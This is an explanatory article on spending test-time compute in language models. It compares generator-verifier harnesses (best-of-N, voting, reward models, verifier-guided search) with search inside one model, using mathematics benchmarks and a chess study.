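# Sampling with an External Verifier or Search Inside One Model: Can a Single Model Replace a Generator-Verifier System?

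## Two ways to spend computation on a question

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after training. Developers can increase it in two main ways. They can write an outer program that collects many answers from a model and has a verifier, a component that scores answers, pick one. Or they can train one model to try an approach, check it and change course within a single long output. Whether such a model can replace a generator-verifier system depends a good deal on what "replace" means. The model might remove the need for a second model, for the outer program, or even for the checking used in its own training.

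### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can yield different answers on different runs.

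A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. The program divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 88% at T = 1 and about 73% at T = 2. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that a higher temperature makes it more likely that at least one sample uses the right approach, but can also lower the average quality of the samples.

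A model that answers with only a number can do very little computation before it answers. Writing a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer, lets it do more, because later tokens can depend on the intermediate results it has written. Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with a word problem: John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years. How old is John now? A model that answers immediately may output 20 because it associates "twice" with "10". If it first writes that Mary is now 7, it is much more likely to reach 14.

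Test-time compute can go into more chains of reasoning or into longer ones. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, call these parallel and sequential scaling. They use a separate term, internal scaling, for a model trained to set the length of its own reasoning, without an outside program arranging several calls. The separate term is useful because a program that repeatedly prompts a model to revise its draft also produces a long sequence of reasoning, but the program still controls the search.

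### Sampling, scoring and selecting

In a generator-verifier system, the outer program, or harness, sends the question to the generator N times. It sends the question and each answer to the verifier, which returns a score, and then returns the answer with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N, and the next section covers its mathematics. A harness without a verifier can use majority voting instead, which returns the most frequent answer. This assumes that sound reasoning leads to the same answer while faulty reasoning leads to many different wrong ones.

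Suppose four samples on the age problem end in 20, 20, 26 and 14. Coverage is the chance that at least one sample is correct, and here one is. The system still has to pick it out, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calls the selection problem. Majority voting fails because it returns 20. A verifier that halves each answer, adds three and checks whether the result is 10 accepts only 14.

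If the verifier can score a partial solution, the harness can also intervene before an answer is complete, stopping an attempt that is going badly and restarting from an earlier point that looked promising. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that these two operations are enough to implement any tree search. This is still external search, however elaborate the tree, because the program stores the branches and chooses among them, while the model supplies next steps and perhaps scores.

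### Search within one output

In internalised search, the model writes out the search tree as a single sequence of text. The output contains an attempt, a check, a remark that the attempt failed, a return to an earlier point and another attempt. On the age problem, the model might write, "Twice 10 is 20. But Mary is 10 in three years, not now. So Mary is 7 and John is 14. Check: 7 plus 3 is 10." The model's own next-token probabilities, rather than a separate program, determine when it checks, abandons a bad branch and stops.

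Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary text teaches search poorly because textbooks give finished solutions and leave out the dead ends. In their notation, the real process runs from a question q through exploratory thoughts z₁, …, z_K to the solution steps and the answer, but published solutions omit the z's. Developers can train a model to produce these thoughts by using written-out traces of a search as training data, or by rewarding any output that ends in a correct answer.

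Xiang and colleagues give two arguments for searching inside one model. The model can use its earlier attempts to avoid repeating them, whereas independent samples are generated without access to one another. Further training could also improve the search procedure itself, perhaps beyond hand-written tree searches. But the model has to check for mistakes with the same weights that made them. A bad branch also stays in the output and can influence everything after it, whereas a harness can delete it.

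Text that reads like a search is only weak evidence that a search took place. Xiao and Zhu note that a model may compute its answer in its hidden activations before writing the reasoning, or reach a correct answer after reasoning that makes no sense. So a phrase like "let me check" proves little until someone tests whether the check changes the answer.

### Kinds of verifier

An exact verifier does not err on the property it tests. A formal proof checker, the standard example, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. But it does not test whether the formal statement captures the question someone meant to ask. Similarly, a program can run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. Simple rules for comparing answers can also reject correct ones. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*,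 give the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

Where no exact test exists, developers use learned verifiers. An outcome reward model scores whole answers and is trained on examples labeled right or wrong. Its weakness is that an answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. For example, a solution might say that John will be 20 in three years, then subtract three years for John and three for Mary, and reach the correct answer of 14 through a faulty argument.

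A process reward model scores each step, given the question and the steps before it. Xiao and Zhu describe combining these scores by taking either the average or the minimum, which rates a solution by its weakest step. Labeling the steps for training takes the most work. Experts can label each step by hand, or a program can have the language model continue many times from a given step and use the share of continuations that reach the known answer as the step's label. The automatic method measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the step is valid.

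A prompted verifier is a language model instructed to judge an answer. It writes a critique, and the harness can extract a number from its output, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct" when it gives its verdict. It needs no new architecture, and developers can also train it for the job. All learned verifiers, including prompted ones, share a weakness that *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes: a generator optimized for high scores can find wrong outputs that the verifier rates highly.

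### Three jobs, and how training uses one of them

A verifier can be used at three stages. During training, its verdict can serve as a reward. During a run, it can provide feedback, such as a low score for a branch or an error message that the model reads before trying again. At the end of the run, it can select among finished answers. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a score used as a reward permanently changes the model's weights and so affects every later question, while the same score used to guide a search affects only that search.

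Reinforcement learning from checkable answers is the main way to use a verifier as a reward. The developer collects problems with known answers, the model writes several attempts at each, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. In a common variant, the update compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If the correct answer is 14 and four attempts give 20, 20, 26 and 14, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and the others score 0.25 below. The reward depends only on the final answer, so if checking and backtracking become more frequent, it's because outputs that contained them matched the key more often.

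### The generation-verification gap

Selection by a model can help only if the model's judgements carry information that its answers alone don't. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) formalises this as the generation-verification gap, gap(f, g), for a generator f and a verifier g. If J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, the gap is their average quality after reweighting by g's scores, so that high-scoring answers count for more, minus J(f).

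Suppose a generator is right on 40% of its samples, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, the verifier accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all samples, so the gap is about 27 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, however high. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which for a single question divides the gap by the generator's error rate. Here that is 27 points out of 60, or about 44%.

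When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain by judging its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more loosely, allowing any rule for choosing among samples, including majority voting, as long as the chosen answer is right more often than a single sample.

People often justify the gap by saying that checking is easier than solving. That's clearly true for the age problem, where one substitution checks the answer. It's much less obvious for a long argument in prose, and Xiang and colleagues allow that verification may be as hard as generation or harder. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), much of the work on self-correction tacitly assumes a positive gap.

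### Three senses of "replace"

Take the age problem again, with a generator, a separately trained verifier and a harness that passes four answers from one to the other.

The mildest form of replacement removes only the separate verifier model. The harness still collects 20, 20, 26 and 14, but it now sends each answer back to the generator with a request to judge it. In this shared-weights system, one model generates and judges answers in separate calls. The developer has one fewer model to train and run but still needs the harness and the judging calls, and the results depend on the model's gap with respect to itself.

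In a stronger sense, the single model also replaces the outer program. A single-run system receives the question once, and the false start at 20, the check and the correction to 14 all happen in one continuous output. Tools make this distinction somewhat less clear. The model might write a line of code that halves 14 and adds 3, then read the result before answering. Another program has to execute that line, but it doesn't choose what to try or which answer to return, so the search still happens inside the model even though the check happens outside it. Similarly, a single-run system that uses a proof checker has no outer program directing the search but still has an exact verifier.

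In the strongest sense, a single model would also be trained without a verifier. A model that answers alone may owe its skill to training on thousands of problems with an answer key, which served as a verifier. Without one, the developer needs another source of reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* examines one candidate, agreement with the majority of the model's own samples. On the four attempts above, that rule would reward both 20s and make the 14 less likely. The model can learn from this rule only where the majority is right more often than an individual sample.

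These replacements are largely independent. A shared-weights system may have learned to judge without an answer key, and a single-run system may have learned everything from an answer key.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A single-run system might beat a generator with a verifier on some test only because its base model is stronger, and the reverse could also happen. Both systems should therefore start from the same base model.

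Training is harder to equalise, because models learn internalised search through training. Comparing a model that has had such training with an older generator under a harness mixes the effect of training with the effect of where the search happens. Xiang and colleagues raise a related concern about the harness, that the generator may have been under-trained and more training would make outer search unnecessary. One workable design compares one long run of a trained model with many runs of the same model under a harness. Another gives both arrangements the same training data and compute, including the compute used to train the verifier.

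*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts the computation used for both generation and verification on each question, because computation used for verification could have generated more candidates. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) adds that a system that answers and then checks the answer in a second call should be compared with one given a longer first attempt.

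The unit used to measure computation can also affect the result. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) notes that one long chain takes more operations than several short ones with the same total number of tokens, because each new token draws on all the text before it. The long chain can also take more time, since its steps must run in order while separate samples can run side by side. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares methods at a fixed number of operations and leaves comparison at a fixed waiting time as a separate question. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the computation used for generation, evaluation and verification separately, along with the elapsed time.

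Both systems must also have the same access to tools. A harness with a proof checker can get reliable verdicts that a model without one can't, and a thousand submissions to the checker provide more information than one. The systems must also be scored on the same measure. Coverage counts a question as solved if any answer in the system's pool is correct, whether or not the system can identify it, while a single run is scored only on the answer it returns. That answer should be compared with the one the harness selects.

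## Many samples and a separate verifier in mathematics

Mathematics suits the generator-verifier approach because a program can check numerical answers against a key while the verifier is being trained, even though there is no key for the new problems the system is later given. The experiments that established the approach date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their findings about sampling and selection have held up better. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly revised estimates of how much a verifier helps once the compute it uses is counted.

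### The first trained verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues established this approach using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They collected GSM8K, 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and kept 1,000 for testing. They trained a generator briefly on worked solutions, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. For each new problem, the harness used best-of-N, sampling 100 solutions and returning the one the verifier scored highest.

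With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter pair slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model answering in one attempt. Cobbe and colleagues described this as roughly the gain from a model 30 times larger. But the pair used more computation on each question. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one solution of the same length with the large model, not counting the verifier's computation.

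Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier separate to guard against overfitting. As the generator trained for longer, its accuracy in one attempt kept improving, but its coverage with 100 samples fell after the first few passes through the data because the samples became too alike. A separate verifier let them stop training the generator early. They wrote that "in principle, it should be possible to combine these models", and the two were already closely related. The verifier worked slightly better when it started from the generator's weights, and better again when it kept learning to write solutions as well as score them. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics.

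In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on human judgements of every step instead of labels based on final answers. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over verifiers trained on final answers. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports a resulting accuracy of 78.2% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems harder than GSM8K.

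Researchers have since looked for cheaper step labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), Math-Shepherd took them from sampled continuations, OmegaPRM used tree search to produce them in bulk, and RL Tango trained a step-level verifier from final-answer rewards alone. *LeanPRM* itself takes step labels from Lean, a formal proof checker. It is still unsettled whether a verifier works outside its training material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that language models prompted to criticise each step do better.

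### How coverage grows with more samples

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 0.1, coverage is 65% after 10 samples, 88% after 20 and 99.5% after 50. Each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample fails by 0.9, so on a single problem that chance falls exponentially.

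The failure rate averaged over a whole benchmark falls much more slowly than the failure rate on a single problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that average coverage c after k samples often followed the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), with a and b fitted to each model and task. When coverage rises towards 100%, both constants are negative and the failure rate eventually shrinks as a power of k, so each tenfold increase in samples cuts it by the same factor.

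Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to unequal difficulty among problems. If a benchmark's problems have values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of failing k times is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which equals 1/(k + 1). That leaves about 9% of problems unsolved after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A single problem with p = 0.5, the benchmark's average, would have about a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after only 10 samples.

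Easy problems stop contributing to the average failure rate almost immediately. After k samples, most unsolved problems have p below roughly 1/k, so the speed of further progress depends on how many problems have p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), for a positive b, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions. The evenly spread benchmark is the case b = 1. They confirmed this on samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn from Pythia, a family of small open models, for 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially at its own rate, while the average followed a power law.

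This makes coverage easier to forecast. On synthetic data with a known exponent, estimating the spread of difficulty first produced about a tenth as much error as fitting a line to the coverage curve. But a smooth curve for a whole benchmark is a poor predictor for any one problem, since a problem with p = 0 stays unsolved however many samples are drawn.

In Brown and colleagues' mathematical experiments, coverage rose much higher with more samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of 128 MATH problems rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, which is all but two of the problems. The coverage of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. At a fixed number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model always had higher coverage on MATH than the 70-billion-parameter version.

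When a proof checker can test every sample, coverage equals the success rate. Ordinary word problems have no such checker, so the system must still choose an answer from the samples. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-N with an off-the-shelf reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the best result on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem out of 128. Majority voting stalls because the share of samples behind each answer stabilizes, after which more samples don't change which answer wins.

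On GSM8K problems, even the rare correct answers usually came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers and judged the reasoning valid in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. So a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect, at least on problems as easy as those in GSM8K.

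### The ceiling on an imperfect verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones on the problem with p = 0.1 and N = 20, where coverage is 88%. A sample is correct and accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Only two thirds of accepted answers are therefore correct, despite the verifier's low error rates, because the generator produces nine wrong answers for every correct one.

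The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the 20 samples is 1 − (1 − 0.135)^20, or about 94.5%. Two-thirds of accepted answers are correct, so a harness that picks one at random succeeds about 63% of the time (0.945 × 2/3). With 40 samples, the chance of at least one acceptance rises to 99.7%, but the success rate rises only to 66%. More samples don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are correct, so the success rate can't exceed 67%, however many samples are drawn.

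In general, if the verifier accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, the ceiling is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

False acceptances lower the ceiling more than false rejections do. If the verifier in the example accepted every correct answer, the ceiling would rise only from 67% to 69%, while cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 5% to 1% would raise it to 91%. Harder problems also have lower ceilings. At p = 0.01, the ceiling with the original verifier is 15%, even though 500 samples give coverage above 99%. With an exact verifier, b is zero and there is no ceiling.

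Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They used programming tasks instead of mathematics because the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks have both a short set of tests and a much more thorough one. They used the short set as the verifier and treated programs that passed the thorough set as correct. Programs by weaker models were more likely than those by stronger models to pass the short tests but fail the thorough ones. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited resampling. The formula above partly explains this, since a lower p leaves more wrong answers among those accepted.

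Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by accepting wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. Easy tasks yield an accepted program within the first few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where accepted programs are more often wrong. They also point out that nobody would have noticed the problem if the same short tests had been used both to select the programs and to score the benchmark.

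The ceiling in mathematics depends on the verifier, and experiments on code can't determine how low it is. The argument applies to any harness that treats all accepted answers alike. Best-of-N ranks them, so it can do better or worse than choosing at random.

### When a wrong answer gets the highest score

Cobbe and colleagues had already found that best-of-N improved their 6-billion-parameter system's performance up to 400 samples per problem, after which performance declined. They attributed the decline to a growing risk of finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the general phenomenon in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A learned score only approximates what developers want, and beyond some point, selecting harder for the score lowers the quality it is meant to measure. In a large sample, the highest-scoring answer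 tends to be one that the verifier greatly overrated.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze best-of-N sampling, which succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. For large N, the result therefore depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n), so as n grows, the standard deviations come to matter more than the means.

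If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the two expected maxima equal gives the approximate turning point,

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 90. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 66 million. A small change in the verifier can therefore determine whether over-optimisation appears in practice. The formula is a leading-order estimate and does not account for wrong answers usually outnumbering correct ones.

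The opposite can also happen. If a verifier scores wrong answers higher on average but its scores for correct answers vary more, accuracy falls and then recovers as more samples are drawn. Yano and colleagues show that even when accuracy climbs steadily towards 100%, it does so at a polynomial rate if scores are normally distributed, whereas with perfect selection the rate would be exponential.

They tested the account on samples published by Brown and colleagues, using six reward models and 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often had larger variance, a combination that makes best-of-N accuracy rise and then fall. On real scores, best-of-N accuracy often improved slowly, levelled off or got worse while coverage kept rising. The exact formulas were tested most closely on synthetic normal scores, so for real verifiers the theory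 explains the shape of a curve better than it predicts the peak.

### Better verifiers, and votes weighted by scores

One way to address these limits is to build a better verifier. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), the generator also judged its own randomly sampled answers in separate calls, and results kept improving as this was scaled up. The method raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance above that of o1-Preview, an early model trained to reason at length. So the plateau that Brown and colleagues saw near 100 samples came from the selection methods they tried, not from a general limit on sampling.

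Another reply is to keep the imperfect verifier but change how the harness uses it. In the example with p = 0.1, suppose one wrong answer turns up in 20% of samples. Majority voting returns that answer however many samples it has. If the verifier first removes 95% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, the remaining correct answers amount to 9% of the original samples and the remaining copies of the common wrong answer to 1%. A vote among accepted answers then finds the correct one almost every time once N is large, and the 67% ceiling no longer applies. This works because wrong answers scatter or get filtered out. If the verifier accepted the common wrong answer half the time, that answer would still make up 10% of the original samples and would win the vote however many samples were drawn.

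*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves more generally that the accuracy of a vote converges to a limit as samples increase, and that with weighted votes the limit depends only on the generator and the scorer. Informally, weighting raises the limit as long as the scorer gives correct answers higher scores on average. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had found a simpler combination of scoring and voting useful, taking a vote among only the three to five highest-scoring solutions out of 100.

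The idea still helps with much stronger generators. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The researchers trained a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters on groups of solutions to the same problem, using a loss that pushed every correct solution's score above every wrong one's. The verifier read the finished solution without the long reasoning before it. The researchers combined its scores with votes in two ways. One adds up the scores of the samples that gave each answer. The other averages those scores and subtracts a penalty of 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of samples that gave the answer.

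The penalty sharply lowers suspiciously high scores for answers that appear only once. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once with a perfect score of 1 drops to about 0.13, while one that appears ten times with an average score of 0.6 drops to about 0.44. The table gives accuracy on two years of the AIME, an American high-school competition, with 32 samples for every method except the first.

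| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| Vote weighted by scores | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% |

Best-of-N does worse here than majority voting, which doesn't use the verifier. On AIME 2025, voting scores 14.7 points higher than a single run, and adding the verifier gains at most another 2.5. For this model, most of the benefit of the external system comes from drawing many samples and comparing them, which requires a harness but no second model. But the single run had a far smaller budget, so these figures don't show how well one much longer run would have done.

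### Verifiers that reason in text

The small verifier in that experiment is discriminative, meaning it reads a solution once and outputs a number. A generative verifier writes a critique before its verdict, as prompted verifiers do. It can also use more computation by writing several critiques and averaging their verdicts. But one critique can take as much computation as a solution, or more. Early evaluations did not count this computation when they compared generative verifiers with majority voting at equal numbers of solutions.

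*When To Solve, When To Verify* includes the compute used for verification in its comparison. If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, generating S solutions with V critiques each takes as much compute as generating S(1 + λV) solutions. For a fine-tuned verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, λ was 2, so the compute for eight solutions with 32 critiques each could instead have produced 520 solutions to vote on the answer.

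On MATH, the generative verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better. The verifier had seemed more efficient when the methods were compared by number of solutions, because it matched voting with a quarter as many. Results were similar on AIME 2025 with QwQ-32B, a newer model trained to reason at length. The verifier needed 4 times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much to do 2.5% better.

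These multiples understate the value of verification for someone with a large computing budget, because majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The gains from verification were also larger on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. On AIME 2024, the generative verifier nearly doubled the accuracy of voting but used 256 times the computation. A fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with as little as a sixteenth of the computation.

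The best number of solutions grew with the budget C as C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution grew as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

A scoring model that needs little compute is harder to beat than plain voting. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10^16 operations. Scoring them with the discriminative verifier added 2%. Critiquing each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier built on the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator, added over 150%. When its scores were combined with voting, the discriminative verifier beat Heimdall by 6.1% at a budget of 5 × 10^15 operations and by 2.5% at 10^16. Above about 2.2 × 10^16, extra solutions helped little,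 and Heimdall, with two critiques per solution, did better than the discriminative verifier.

Both studies count only the computation used to answer questions, not what it took to train the verifiers. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, that training relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote the example critiques using reference solutions. For a developer with little computation available per question, voting is the better choice, combined with a lightweight scorer if one is available. Written critiques become worthwhile on hard problems, after voting has stopped improving. Elapsed time and price can shift these thresholds.

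### Matching the effort to the problem

A fixed number of samples suits few problems. If each sample has probability p of being correct, five samples give 97% coverage at p = 0.5, but reaching 95% takes 59 samples at p = 0.05 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001. Snell and colleagues (2024) studied how to spend test-time compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. According to *When To Solve, When To Verify*, they studied search guided by step-level scores and adaptive revision of answers, and found that prompt difficulty was a key factor in the results. They did not examine the trade-off between generating solutions and verifying them, which the compute-matched tests of 2025 addressed.

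Difficulty isn't known in advance, so an adaptive harness has to estimate it from the samples drawn so far. Yano and colleagues turned their theory into a stopping rule for this. After at least 32 samples, the harness fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops once it passes the estimated turning point. With the reward model most prone to over-optimisation, the rule gave higher accuracy with far fewer samples on problems where best-of-N was getting worse. It did not improve accuracy elsewhere. The rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it can fail where the verifier's scores are most misleading.

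The harness can also vary how often it calls the verifier. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain the trade-off in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* with the example of a monkey at a typewriter. With 26 letters and a perfect check after every letter, the monkey needs 26 tries per letter on average, or 78 for a three-letter word. If the check comes only after all three letters, it needs an average of 17,576 tries. Frequent checks remove errors early, but each check takes compute, and real verifiers make mistakes.

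Chen and colleagues tested settings between best-of-N and beam search, which scores every step and keeps only the best partial solutions. A strong generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best on 500 MATH problems when the verifier checked its work every three steps. It reached about 88% accuracy, slightly higher than with a check at every step, and used roughly a quarter of the computation. A weaker general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-3B, did best on MATH with a check at every step. Choosing the interval to suit the budget and the task gave up to 3.6% higher accuracy than best-of-N, with over 52% less computation. Stronger generators therefore seem to need less frequent checks by an external verifier.

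When a verifier guides generation, its mistakes also affect the search sooner. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling when there were few samples, but eventually fell behind as the number of samples grew. This happened on both GSM8K and MATH, with two 7-billion-parameter generators and with verifiers that scored either steps or expected outcomes. If a verifier misranks partial solutions, the search can discard every path to the correct answer, and voting on the remaining solutions cannot recover it.

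Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, try to keep the guidance without that loss. Their harness generates up to five candidates for each next step and accepts each with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution so far is likely to succeed. The second score is included because a step that merely restates the problem can be correct without making progress. Since acceptance is random, a low-scoring step can still be accepted. The harness builds several solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote.

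Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than with weighted voting or beam search, and fewer generated tokens, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and logic. Their theory guarantees the intended mixture of steps only when the harness accepts one of its proposals. Under the mildest guidance they tested, the harness rejected all five proposals at about 46% of steps and used an approximate rule instead. The token count also leaves out the computation the verifier needs to read the text, which is substantial in their main experiments because a 7-billion-parameter verifier guides a 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

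## Chess with search outside and inside the same model

Chess allows a closer comparison of external and internalised search than mathematics does, because a chess engine can evaluate any position and tournaments give every player a rating. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built both kinds of search on one language model. They worked mainly on chess but also tested Connect Four, Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board) and Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position).

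Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so figures from different tournaments aren't directly comparable.

### One model for moves, values and positions

The model, MAV (short for "multi-action-value"), has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models. It was trained only on text of games, so it can't hold a conversation. The prompt contains a position, or a position and the move just played. In one call, MAV outputs the resulting position, then a list of legal moves with a value for each, then the move it chooses.

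The values in the training data came from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Schultz and colleagues converted a score of c into a winning probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)), so a one-pawn lead gives about a 59% chance of winning. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 64 buckets, gave each its own token and trained MAV to predict the right token. The chess data alone held 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move values.

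MAV assigns a probability to every bucket, so a program can score a move by its most likely bucket or by the average over all of them. The average is more informative because it can distinguish between two moves that will both most likely lead to a draw but differ in their winning chances. Without search, MAV reached an estimated Elo of 2923 with averages and 2875 with the most likely bucket.

MAV also kept track of the board reliably. On Lichess puzzles, 99.9% of the moves it listed were legal, as were 99.7% on randomly generated boards unlike any real game. It can't have played from memory alone, since almost none of the positions it met between moves 20 and 50 of its test games were in its training data.

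### The outer tree search

The outer program used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more deeply than others. It stores a tree of positions and grows it through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of

V/N + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here N is the number of times the search has tried the move, V is the sum of the values those tries returned, N_total is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, P is the model's initial preference for the move and c is a constant. The V/N term favours moves whose tries have returned high values on average, while the other term favours moves that MAV rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

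When a simulation reaches a new position, the program calls MAV once. It uses the highest move value in the output as the position's value and passes that back up the path, adjusting for whose turn it is. After a fixed number of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often. In chess, the program needs no separate rules engine because MAV supplies the legal moves and new positions. If MAV's output is malformed, the program abandons that branch. Since MAV both proposes the moves and evaluates the positions, this is a shared-weights system.

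| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The full search gained 286 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 84% against MAV without search. From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 50 points on average. But the Elo scale is based on Stockfish's ratings in blitz chess. Blitz players have only minutes for a whole game, so a system that takes 12 minutes per move couldn't play it. The system's Stockfish opponents had two seconds per search.

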